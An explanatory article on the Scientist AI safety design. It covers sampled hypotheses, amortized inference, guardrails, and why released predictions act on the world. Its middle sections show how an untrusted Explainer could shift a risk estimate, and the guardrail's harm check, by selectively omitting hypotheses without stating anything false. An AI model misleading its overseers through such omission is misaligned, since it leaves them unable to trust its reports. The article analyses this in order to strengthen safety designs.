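# Whether a Sampled Output Is Used Internally or Released as an Action

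## Sampled hypotheses, released answers and actions

A generative model is a program that produces new items, such as sentences or images, by drawing them at random from a probability distribution. Each item is a sample. Suppose a model draws the sentence "the bank will fail this month". Another program could treat the sentence as a hypothesis, work out how probable it is and what would follow from it, include the result in an average, and delete the sentence, keeping only the average. It could instead append the sentence to the model's context, the text the model continues from, and everything the model generated afterwards would depend on it. Or it could show the sentence to the bank's depositors. Some of them might withdraw their money, and a bank that would have survived might fail.

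The model and its words are the same in all three cases, and only where the words go differs. This difference matters to researchers who think that a very capable AI system would be less dangerous if it only explained and predicted. They want to build non-agentic systems. An agent, in the usual sense, observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. A system might count as non-agentic because of how its makers trained it and what it computes, or because of where its samples go. If the destination decides this, an engineer could make a non-agentic system agentic by redirecting a single output, without changing the model.

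Whether a sampled output is used internally or released matters directly for the Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, because it uses sampled hypotheses in its calculations and can also release answers to people. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in 2025, and it has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

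### From samples to probabilities

Large language models, the most familiar generative models, take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats until it samples a stop token (*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, 2026). A generated sentence is therefore one sample from a vast number of possible sentences. Given the same question again, the model might produce "the bank will survive".

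The probability of a sentence as text is different from the probability that the sentence is true, though the two are easy to confuse. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that a language model's probabilities describe how likely certain tokens are to follow an input, not how likely a claim is to be true. For example, "The bank will fail" may be a very likely continuation of a newspaper column even if the bank is unlikely to fail.

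A latent hypothesis is a statement about the world whose truth nobody has observed and which may explain what people have observed. If a bank delays publishing its accounts, the delay is an observation, and "the bank is hiding losses on property loans" and "the auditor is ill" are both latent hypotheses that would explain it.

Weighing such hypotheses requires a prior, the probabilities that hold before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule uses the evidence to turn the prior into a posterior, the updated probabilities. In a made-up example, 10 in every 1,000 banks are about to fail, and 60% of those delay their accounts, as do 5% of sound banks. Among 1,000 banks, 6 failing banks and about 50 sound ones will then be late, so learning that a bank is late raises its estimated probability of failing from 1% to roughly 11% (6 in 56). The calculation changes this estimate without affecting the bank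 itself.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Scientist AI, proposes doing the same with whole theories about how the world works. A theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the theory were true. The prior favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. To predict an event, the ideal system would average the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posteriors. The averaging is meant to avoid overlooking possible harm. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, a method that settles on a single theory may report no danger, while the average keeps a substantial probability of harm.

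No computer can calculate that average exactly for complex questions. In the paper's example, the probability that grass is wet if it is raining is easy to state, but the probability that it is raining if the grass is wet requires a sum over the other things that could have wetted it, including snow, sleet and a neighbour's sprinkler. The number of combinations grows exponentially. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods approximate the sum by drawing many new samples for each question, but Bengio and colleagues consider these methods often slow and inaccurate.

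They prefer amortized inference. Engineers train a neural network once to approximate the computationally demanding calculation, and the network then gives a quick approximate answer to each later query. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over many uses. In the 2025 plan, much of the training material consists of hypotheses about causes and effects sampled by one part of the system. The network learns to make inferences from this synthetic data, so a sampled hypothesis can shape the system's answers long before a user asks a question. Those answers are still approximations and, with finite computing power, may differ from the true posterior.

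### The Scientist AI in outline

The Scientist AI is a research programme, and much of the engineering is still to be done. Its vocabulary has also changed. The 2025 paper uses the terms "world model" and "inference machine". *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), uses "generator" and "estimator". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives the formal safety argument (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), uses "Predictor", "Explainer", "Scaffold" and "Guardrail".

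| Function | Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Fornasiere and colleagues, March 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates hypotheses | World model | Generator | Explainer |
| Returns probabilities | Inference machine | Estimator | Predictor |
| Controls queries and releases | No named part | No named part | Scaffold |
| Blocks outputs with high predicted harm | Guardrail | A second instance of the system, as a filter | Guardrail |

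The names in a row are not exact equivalents. The 2025 world model was supposed to output a posterior over theories, so that a theory's chance of being sampled reflected its probability of being true. The 2026 Explainer only proposes statements worth considering, and the Predictor supplies their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

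Fornasiere and colleagues write that the hypothesis generator need not meet the high safety standards of the estimator, and that misleading or even self-serving arguments do no harm so long as a neutral estimator evaluates them. They compare the generator and estimator to an untrusted prover and a trustworthy verifier in the theory of computation, where a verifier of limited power can benefit from advice it has no reason to trust. The comparison fits hypotheses sent to the estimator, but it applies less clearly to those shown to a person, who may find a false explanation persuasive whatever probability is shown with it.

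Before training, a step called contextualization rewrites the raw data. If a newspaper reports that a bank is in trouble, the dataset records that the newspaper wrote this on a certain date, which is true whether or not the bank is in trouble. Only direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven statements are recorded as plain facts. The newspaper's claim itself becomes a latent hypothesis, which the design requires the Explainer to include among the possible explanations of the report. This is meant to make the Predictor explain what people write instead of learning to write as they do. Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for contextualization but do not yet offer a finished algorithm.

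The trained Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. LawZero gives the example of the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output 0.05. According to an outside summary of the design in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), the Predictor can answer directly or by averaging over latent statements that the Explainer proposes. For the bank, these might be "the bank is hiding losses on property loans" and "a larger bank has agreed to buy it". The Predictor would estimate how probable each statement is, and how probable the bank's failure is if that statement is true. Averaging is slower, but it is included because a network's immediate answer may be incoherent, much as human snap judgments are.

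Up to this point, nothing has left the system. The Scaffold is ordinary code that calls the Predictor, and possibly other tools, and determines what to release. Before releasing an answer, it calls the guardrail, which is also a Predictor but estimates harm. The guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld. If the difference passes a threshold, the Scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of the Predictor's estimate. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates 55%, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm, so the user gets no number. A forecast that a bank will fail would need a similar check, since publishing it could start a run on the bank.

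According to Bengio and colleagues, the system can return the Explainer's statements together with the probability, as a trace that helps people follow the reasoning. The same sampled sentence can therefore be used in a calculation and later shown to a user.

The design also puts any agency a task requires in the Scaffold. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, an outside account from September 2026, describes an external scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as deploying a software patch, while *AI Safety* (2026) has the Predictor forecast the consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept that a Scaffold may call an untrusted agentic model, and that the system as a whole may then be agentic even though the Predictor is not. The 2025 paper treated scaffolding mainly as a danger, because a user could use a program to ask repeatedly what an agent would do and then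 carry out the answers. By 2026 it was an official component, on the reasoning that agency in code people can read and audit is better than agency hidden in a network's weights. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states explicitly that the safety argument concerns hidden goals in the Predictor itself and does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top of it.

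### The three pillars of agency

Distinguishing the agentic parts of a system from the rest requires an account of agency. LawZero's account builds on ideas from the researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark, and rests on three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a scale, which can only display weights, with a chess robot that moves pieces and a language model with internet access, which can send emails and run code. Bengio and colleagues give the extreme example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but is totally paralyzed and so cannot act on the world.

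Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it favours winning over losing. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, does not have it if its training rewards only matching the data. If its makers artificially count one category double, it has a slight preference.

The remaining pillar, intelligence, covers the acquisition and use of knowledge through learning, memory and reasoning. LawZero does not want to limit it, because a predictor with little knowledge is not very useful.

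Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. As a precaution, they restrict both affordances and goal-directedness, because neither is all-or-nothing.

A language model's affordances depend on where its outputs go. If it is disconnected from the internet, for example, it can no longer send email. LawZero's treatment of language models suggests that goal-directedness can also depend on how outputs are used, even though it looks more like a property that training puts in or leaves out. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text, but can easily become so through the scaffolding around it. Humans are agents, so when a program samples word after word in a context that sets a goal, the resulting text often amounts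 to agentic behaviour by imitation. The training is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the samples are used.

The 2025 paper claims that the Scientist AI's "actions" (the paper's quotation marks) consist strictly of computing probabilistic answers. The paper argues that the data and the prior fix a single correct probability for each well-posed query, so the system has no room to pick an answer for its effects. It adds that a real network will only approximate that probability.

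Later in the same paper, in section 3.7.1, Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not isolate the system from the world. Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, still inform their users' decisions and actions. Even a question-answering system, they write, may therefore count as an agent that interacts with its environment indirectly. This influence would be a concern if the system had goals of its own. A system that maximised its long-run accuracy, for instance, might give answers that make the world more predictable. The concern remains even without such a goal, because releasing a prediction can change the probability of the predicted event, and sometimes several different predictions would each prove correct if released. Bengio and colleagues respond mainly by keeping the real-world effects of answers out of training, a requirement that the 2026 texts call consequence invariance.

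After this concession, "computing probabilistic answers" is still a fair description of the Predictor, but an incomplete one of a system with users. By July 2026, the terminology reflected this difference. Bengio and colleagues write that conditioning on a dataset updates beliefs without changing the world, whereas deploying a prediction can affect future events and "is an action". On this usage, an 11% estimate that the bank will fail is not an action while it remains inside the calculation. It becomes one when the Scaffold sends it to the depositors, even though the Predictor is the same in either case.

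## How a sampled hypothesis is used inside a probability calculation

The system computes an estimate before the Scaffold can release it. Suppose a banking supervisor asks how likely a bank is to fail within a year (y), given that its accounts are late and its share price has halved (x). The Predictor can answer directly, or the system can average over latent hypotheses, which is slower.

On the slower route, the Explainer proposes hypotheses relevant to the question. In this made-up case it proposes three, exactly one of which is true: the bank is hiding losses on property loans, it is sound but short of cash, or a larger bank has agreed to buy it. The Predictor estimates the probability of each hypothesis given x, then answers the supervisor's question three times, each time assuming a different hypothesis is true.

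| Latent hypothesis | Its posterior probability | Probability of failure if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden losses | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Cash shortage | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Takeover | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.59 |

The answer is 0.59. With h standing for a hypothesis, the calculation is

P(y | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) P(y | x, h).

This is the law of total probability. It holds exactly when the hypotheses exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

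Real questions have far too many possible hypotheses to list, so a Monte Carlo estimate replaces the full sum with an average over random draws. The system draws N hypotheses, each with its posterior probability P(h | x), and computes

P(y | x) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ P(y | x, hᵢ).

The posterior weights no longer appear in the formula because more probable hypotheses are drawn more often. In the bank example, the typical error is about 0.10 with ten draws and 0.03 with a hundred. Ten draws also have an 11% chance of missing the takeover, but this is sampling error, which more draws reduce.

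The July 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues differs slightly from the textbook one. The Explainer samples a small set of statements, sometimes in a structure such as a chain, where each statement's probability depends on the ones before it. The system samples a truth value for each statement from the Predictor's probabilities, and the Predictor answers the query given those values. The system can repeat this with other sets of statements and return the average. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the statements are not kept unless the Scaffold releases them as an explanation. Ordinary generated reasoning, by contrast, stays in the context and affects all the text that follows.

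### What a missing hypothesis does to the answer

Now suppose that the Explainer never proposes the takeover. The system rescales the weights of the two remaining hypotheses from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375, so that they add up to 1. The probability of failure becomes 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.4, or about 0.71. If the supervisor closes any bank whose probability of failure exceeds 0.65, this bank closes, although it would have stayed open under the full calculation. In both cases the supervisor sees only the final probability, which depends on the hypotheses the Explainer sampled and the ones it missed.

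Other omissions move the answer by different amounts:

| Hypotheses proposed | Answer after rescaling | Above 0.65? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.59 | No |
| All but the takeover | 0.71 | Yes |
| All but the cash shortage | 0.67 | Yes |
| All but the hidden losses | 0.28 | No |

The Predictor's answers about the individual hypotheses are correct in every row. An Explainer could therefore get anything from 0.28 to 0.71 by choosing which hypotheses to leave out, without making a false statement. Proposing only one hypothesis would make the range wider.

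If the omitted hypotheses have a total posterior weight of w, the rescaled answer is off by at most w, since they make up only that share of the true average. Omitting an improbable hypothesis is therefore usually harmless, but the estimated risk of a rare catastrophe may depend entirely on one. Suppose an action is dangerous only under a hypothesis with weight 0.02, and under that hypothesis it is 90% likely to cause harm. Omitting the hypothesis lowers the estimated probability of harm from 1.8% to zero. The guardrail can use the same averaging, so it can make the same mistake.

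### What importance weighting corrects

An Explainer may also propose every hypothesis but in the wrong proportions, for example drawing the hidden losses 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A plain average of the Predictor's answers then approaches 0.77 instead of 0.59. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying the Predictor's answer for each draw by P(h | x) / q(h), where q(h) is the probability that the Explainer proposes h. The weights are 0.625 for the hidden losses, 3 for the cash shortage and 2 for the takeover, and the weighted average approaches 0.59.

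The method requires q(h) to be above zero for every hypothesis that contributes to the answer. If the Explainer never proposes the takeover, the calculation omits it, no matter how many draws the program takes. If the program divides the weighted total by the number of draws, the result approaches 0.57, because the takeover's contribution of 0.02 is missing. The weights then average 0.8 instead of 1, which shows that a fifth of the probability is missing. Many programs can compute the posterior only up to a constant factor, so they divide by the sum of the weights instead. Their result approaches 0.71, and the weights no longer show that any probability is missing.

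Importance weighting also takes the Predictor's probabilities as given, so it cannot correct errors in them. Even with complete coverage, one sample's weight can far outweigh the others. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, applied importance weights to reasoning traces, the text a language model writes before its answer, which can run to thousands of tokens. The weight of a trace includes the product of a ratio for every token, and a ratio of 1.01 repeated over 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000. Zhou and colleagues replaced the product with the geometric mean of the ratios, in effect the ratio for a typical token, which introduced some bias but made the estimates steadier.

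### Whether the Explainer can be left untrusted

Fornasiere and colleagues rely on a neutral Predictor to limit the effect of a misleading Explainer, whose statements count only as much as the Predictor's probabilities allow. Suppose the Explainer proposes that the government has secretly guaranteed all the bank's debts, which would make the bank's failure look unlikely. If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.001, it has almost no effect on the average.

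Bengio and colleagues also argue that an explanation that sounds good but does not support its conclusion should raise the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), because the training objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities. On their account, a chain of reasoning that is plausible at every step cannot reach a harmful conclusion without incurring this penalty.

This works well against false statements but less well against selective omission, because the calculation that gives 0.71 contains no false statement for the Predictor to reject. LawZero's comparison with provers and verifiers is also weakest for omission. A valid proof stays valid whatever else the prover might have mentioned, and a prover who leaves out a necessary step fails to convince the verifier. But a probability depends on everything relevant to the question, so checking statements one at a time does not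 reveal that one is missing.

The design has a partial defence, because the Predictor allows for the possibility that all the proposed statements are false. If the only statements proposed are the hidden losses and the cash shortage, the possible cases are the first, the second, or neither. A coherent Predictor gives "neither" its proper weight of 0.2, with no rescaling. It must still estimate how likely the bank is to fail in that case. If it returns 0.1, the answer is 0.59, even though the Explainer never proposed a takeover. But the Predictor has to produce that 0.1 by its fast route, whose unreliability is the reason for having an Explainer. Any estimate above 0.4 pushes the answer past the supervisor's threshold, and 0.7 brings it back to 0.71. With a perfect Predictor, the choice of statements would make no difference and the Explainer would be unnecessary, but the Explainer's choices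 matter more as the Predictor's fast answers become less reliable.

Potash measured the coherence of seven frontier language models, none of them trained as a Scientist AI. He asked each model for a direct probability and, in separate calls, for the values needed to compute the sum. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their sums by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

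A large gap between the two answers suggests that the direct answer is less reliable. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was large as when there was almost no gap. By Potash's cutoff, the gap between 0.59 and 0.71 would count as large. However, the size of the gap does not show which answer is more accurate. Among the items with large gaps, Gemini's sum was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, but Haiku's and DeepSeek's sums had larger average errors than their direct answers, so averaging over hypotheses can make an estimate worse. The test also supplied every possible state of the hidden variable, so it did not measure whether the models would have generated the right hypotheses themselves.

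Two further measures reduce the risk of omission. Reported claims become latent hypotheses, so if the supervisor's file contained a newspaper report of a takeover, the calculation would have to include the takeover as a hypothesis. The 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues would also give the system all existing scientific theories to evaluate, so that it could not overlook one that people had already proposed. Bengio and colleagues concede that no feasible search is sure to find every good theory, and compare the problem to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Secret takeover talks would be in neither the file nor the scientific literature. The Explainer therefore has to be thorough, though it does not have to be honest, and the July 2026 paper sets no standard for thoroughness apart from the rule about reported claims.

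### Training reasoning text as a latent variable

The Explainer has a precursor in a study that Bengio co-wrote. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treated a language model's chain of thought as a latent variable. If X is a question, Z a chain of thought and Y an answer, then

p(Y | X) = Σ_Z p(Z | X) p(Y | X, Z),

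which has the same form as the bank calculation. The chains worth finding are those with a high posterior probability given both the question and the correct answer. For any particular chain, a language model can easily compute a score proportional to this posterior, namely the probability of the question, chain and answer as one text. Drawing chains in the right proportions is hard, because the exact probabilities require a sum over all possible chains.

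Hu and colleagues solved this approximately with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which is trained to produce each item with probability proportional to its score. If one chain scores 6 and another 3, a fully trained GFlowNet produces the first twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest scores and may leave it producing only the first chain. To demonstrate the difference, the researchers trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to generate random whole numbers evenly between 0 and 100. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence from an even distribution from 3.37 to less than 0.0001. Training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, led the model to produce valid numbers, but some appeared far more often than others.

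In a more realistic test, GPT-J had to decide whether sentences from film reviews stated facts or expressed opinions. Without examples or further training, it was right 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then trained it to generate reasons. For each new review, it sampled ten reasons, gave an answer after each and took the majority answer. This is a crude form of Monte Carlo averaging. The share of "opinion" answers estimates a probability, and the majority vote records only whether that estimate is above or below one half. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of labelled training examples.

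| Training method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on answers only | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet training on reasons | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised training on the sampled reasons | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

Latent reasoning helped most when examples were scarce, and its advantage disappeared with 50 examples. The gains were larger in arithmetic with a simple calculator. After training on sums of three or four numbers, the GFlowNet model solved 40.7% of five-number sums, compared with 12.8% after supervised training and 5.6% after PPO. The PPO model had learned to write sequences that scored highly but contained no valid calculator calls.

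These results show that a sampler of reasoning can learn to cover many useful chains, but it may still omit others. In theory, a GFlowNet can learn from any source of samples that gives every sequence some chance of appearing, which is much the same condition that importance weighting needs. In practice, a training run visits a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and Hu and colleagues list exploration as an open problem. They also note that their method improves a model's inferences but not its knowledge. The scores come from a language model's probabilities of text, whereas a Scientist AI would need probabilities that statements are true.

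The 2025 Scientist AI plan cites this study and suggests training a GFlowNet to find short explanations that make the Predictor's answer less uncertain. That goal is not quite the same as coverage. An Explainer trained this way might favour the hidden losses and the takeover, which nearly settle the question, over the cash shortage, which leaves the answer uncertain. Leaving out the cash shortage would raise the answer to 0.67.

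Later researchers have mostly used variational inference, which trains an approximation to the posterior by raising a lower bound on the probability of the correct answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a simplified version that uses the model's ordinary distribution over chains of thought instead of a separate approximation. Zhou and colleagues kept the separate approximation and gave it the correct answer as a hint, so that it could sample reasoning that leads to that answer. They reported consistent improvements on mathematics, science and programming tests with Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) cites later studies that used GFlowNet training to find diverse solutions to mathematical problems and to improve multi-step reasoning about images.

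*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that hints create a mismatch between training and use. The sampler is given the answer during training but has only the question when someone uses it. An Explainer trained on banks whose outcomes were known would face the same mismatch when asked about a bank that is still open.

Some of the newest methods don't use readable hypotheses. *ReGuLaR* (2026) replaces written reasoning with a shorter sequence of sampled internal states, and *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) also samples its reasoning steps as latent variables inside the network. Doing this would defeat much of the purpose of LawZero's design, in which the Predictor can estimate whether a sentence like "a larger bank has agreed to buy it" is true, and a person can read the sentence. Neither is possible with a list of numbers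 that stands for no particular statement.

### How sampled hypotheses train the Predictor

The Explainer has two roles. It improves answers at run time. During training, it proposes hypotheses for the records in the dataset, and the Predictor learns by assigning probabilities to them.

For example, the Predictor might assign a 10% probability to a bank being in trouble before it takes into account the record "a newspaper wrote that the bank is in trouble". It might assign such a report a probability of 0.6 if the bank is in trouble and 0.1 if it is not. The probability that the bank is in trouble and the newspaper reports it is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the probability that the bank is not in trouble but the newspaper says it is is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total probability of the report is 0.15, so the probability of trouble given the report is 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%.

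Standard latent-variable training uses these proportions to adjust the network. It computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters so that the record becomes more probable. If r is the record, the gradient is

∇ log P(r) = Σₕ P(h | r) ∇ log P(h, r).

Each hypothesis contributes in proportion to its posterior probability. Here, the adjustment that assumes the bank is in trouble has a weight of 0.4, and the one that assumes it is not has 0.6. As other newspapers, court filings and measurements enter the calculation, a hypothesis that helps explain many of them gains weight. Hu and colleagues took a step of this kind when they trained the model on its own sampled reasons, which helped with 10 and 50 examples but hurt with 20 (last row of their table).

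Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only minimum is the true posterior, and they require the latent statements to supply gradients, but they do not commit to this formula. Training only on records of what people have said would give the Predictor little practice at judging whether those claims are true. The sampled hypotheses supply that practice, even where nobody has observed the facts directly.

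A deleted sample can therefore still affect the system's answers through the parameters it helped to set. Omissions also have lasting effects, because a hypothesis that the Explainer does not propose for a record has no term in the sampled gradient, so the Predictor does not learn to weigh it against that record. If the Explainer omits takeovers throughout training, the Predictor may later judge the "neither" case badly. The partial defence against omission would then be weakest for the hypotheses that the Explainer tends to miss.

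## What changes when sampled text is added to the model's context

In the bank calculation, the system uses each sampled hypothesis once and then deletes it. A language model that writes text keeps each sampled token in its context, so every later sample depends on it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) represents such a model as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in the context so far. The formula does not distinguish words a person typed from words the model sampled. Chat programs mark whose turn it is, but both kinds of text enter the same calculation. However, the same words can support different conclusions depending on who produced them.

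### A model's own choice as evidence

Suppose a bank uses a language model to fill in savings plans for its customers, making the choices each customer would make. Half the customers are experts and half are novices, and the model has no information about which kind a given customer is. At each step, an expert would choose option A with probability 0.9 and a novice with probability 0.2. The probability that the first choice is A is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

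If the customer makes the first choice, picking A is evidence of expertise. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "expert" rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82, and the probability that the customer picks A again rises to 0.77.

Now suppose the model makes the first choice by drawing from its own probabilities, and it draws A. The customer has done nothing, so nobody has learned anything about the customer. But if the model conditions on the A in its context in the usual way, it does the same arithmetic as before.

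| Situation | Probability of "expert" | Probability of A at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| No choice yet | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| The customer chose A | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| The model drew A and conditions on it | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| The model drew A and treats it as do(A) | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The error grows with each step. If the model samples a second A, the probability of "expert" rises to 0.95. If it had sampled B first, the probability would have dropped to 0.11. With a long enough plan, the model becomes nearly certain one way or the other, even though the customer has said nothing.

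*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-delusion and traces it to a confounder, a hidden variable that affects both a choice and what comes after it. In the training data, expertise caused people to choose A. When the model samples A without knowing the customer's expertise, expertise did not cause the choice, but the model's probabilities still assume that it did. The remedy is to treat the model's output as an intervention, do(A), which sets the choice from outside and so carries no information about its usual causes.

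After an action a and an observation o, ordinary conditioning weights each hypothesis θ by P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a). Conditioning on do(a) instead removes P(a | θ) but keeps P(o | θ, a), so the model can still learn from the action's consequences. If the customer reads the plan and complains that it is too risky, the complaint is evidence about the customer, even though the plan was not.

Ortega and colleagues give an extreme case with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model watches the expert, it can correctly predict a prize as soon as a box opens. When it picks a box itself, at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty, though the chance is one half.

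They also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who pulled the best arm in 60% of rounds, but it did not know which arm was best. When it conditioned on its own pulls, two of three runs settled on a wrong arm and stayed there for most of the 20 rounds. When it treated its pulls as interventions, all three runs tried several arms and ended mostly on the best one. Three runs per condition illustrate the mechanism but are too few to estimate reliably how often it occurs.

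The remedy is hard to apply to a language model. Either side of a conversation may produce any token, so the model would have to learn every token in two forms, one observed and one intervened on. With three yes-or-no variables, that turns 8 possible histories into 64. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model predicts an expert's next action, draws its own, and then learns what the expert would have done at that point. This requires an expert who is present and knows the hidden facts. A fixed archive of human writing provides no such expert, and Ortega and colleagues left that case open.

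*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) points out that more data of the same kind would not help either, because the model already predicts its training data correctly. The paper proves that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion in the limit, and demonstrates the effect in simple games. Much of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant works this way. The Scientist AI cannot simply adopt this method, because its rules keep the effects of released answers out of training.

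The same group describes a related error, in which the model's action counts as evidence about who is acting. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model trained on random players and asked to continue a winning game opens with a diamond only a third of the time, because most random players who open with a diamond later play a heart and lose. Yet after opening with a diamond, this model would always play the other two, because it has been told that the game is a winning one. Its prediction about the first card therefore assumes that a random player will play the rest, although the model itself will play them.

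### Composing a whole text

When a model writes a complete text, it is correct for it to condition on its earlier words. Suppose the bank wants invented customers for a training course, and the model writes two choices for each. Among real customers, 42.5% would choose A twice, 32.5% would choose B twice and 25% would choose one of each. A model that conditions on its own first choice reproduces these figures. If it treated the first choice as an intervention, the second would be independent of it, and 49.5% of the invented customers would choose one of each, many of them because the model wrote the first choice as an expert's and the second as a novice's.

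The difference is in the order of cause and effect. Ortega and colleagues remark that choosing a box really would settle where the prize is if the choice came first and determined the location. An invented customer is like that prize, because the words come first and the customer is whoever would have written them.

Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point with the game of 20 questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model told to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all the answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a classroom exercise for the same purpose. The object has no identity outside the transcript,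 so the only evidence of what it is comes from the earlier answers, which the model itself produced.

The exception does not cover claims about things outside the text, and most useful text makes some. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, someone asks a model about a research paper. The model does not know who wrote it and guesses "Maxwell". In the human writing that the model learned from, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so once the name is in the context, the model may describe Maxwell's argument and Maxwell's earlier work. But the guess does not change who wrote the paper. A forum post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, shows that this follows directly from imitating better-informed people, because the imitator guesses the missing fact and then acts as confidently as someone who had observed it.

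Both rules can apply to a single reply. When a model writes a letter to a customer, it chooses the tone, so if it starts formally, it should continue formally. But it doesn't determine the customer's balance, so having guessed a figure in the first paragraph is no reason to repeat it in the third.

### Many continuations or one

Conditioning on its own words doesn't harm a model's estimates if the program averages many continuations. In 1,000 two-step continuations of the savings plan, about 550 begin with A, and 425 of these have A again at the second step. The other 450 begin with B, and 125 of them continue with A. So 550 of the 1,000 second choices are A, which is the correct 55%. Each continuation leans too far toward A or B, but the errors cancel, as they do when the system averages over hypotheses about a bank.

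The program could instead keep one continuation and delete the rest. Its probability for the next A would then be 0.77 or 0.28, never 0.55. The same samples gave the right average before, so the error comes from leaving one of them in the context as if somebody had observed it.

Ortega and colleagues note that, for a single choice, drawing an action from the average gives the same result as first drawing a hypothesis, such as "this customer is an expert", and then acting as someone who knew it was true would. From the next choice on, the result depends on how the model treats its earlier actions. A model that treats them as interventions draws a new hypothesis for each choice and updates the probabilities only on information from outside, while a model that conditions on them becomes increasingly tied to the first hypothesis it drew.

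Adding sampled text to the context affects how much a program gains by letting a model try again. Ten separate attempts from the same starting context are independent samples, but ten attempts in one conversation are not, because the model samples each one with the earlier ones in its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured the effect in agents built on small language models, which tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed. The error message marked the call as wrong, but the call remained in the context verbatim as an example to continue. The study identifies this verbatim copy as the problem, so removing it might work better than adding a warning.

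### Mistakes that stay in the context

The theory predicts that a model will become more confident in an error when the error is already in its context. Researchers have tested this in several experiments by writing false histories and attributing them to the model.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They scored each turn on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited error did not count against it. At turn 100, the models made more mistakes when their history contained more wrong totals. The largest models tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect when the history was correct,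 but they also got worse when it contained errors. In terms of the savings plan, the hidden variable is whether the author of the text is careful or careless, and wrong totals in the history are evidence of a careless author.

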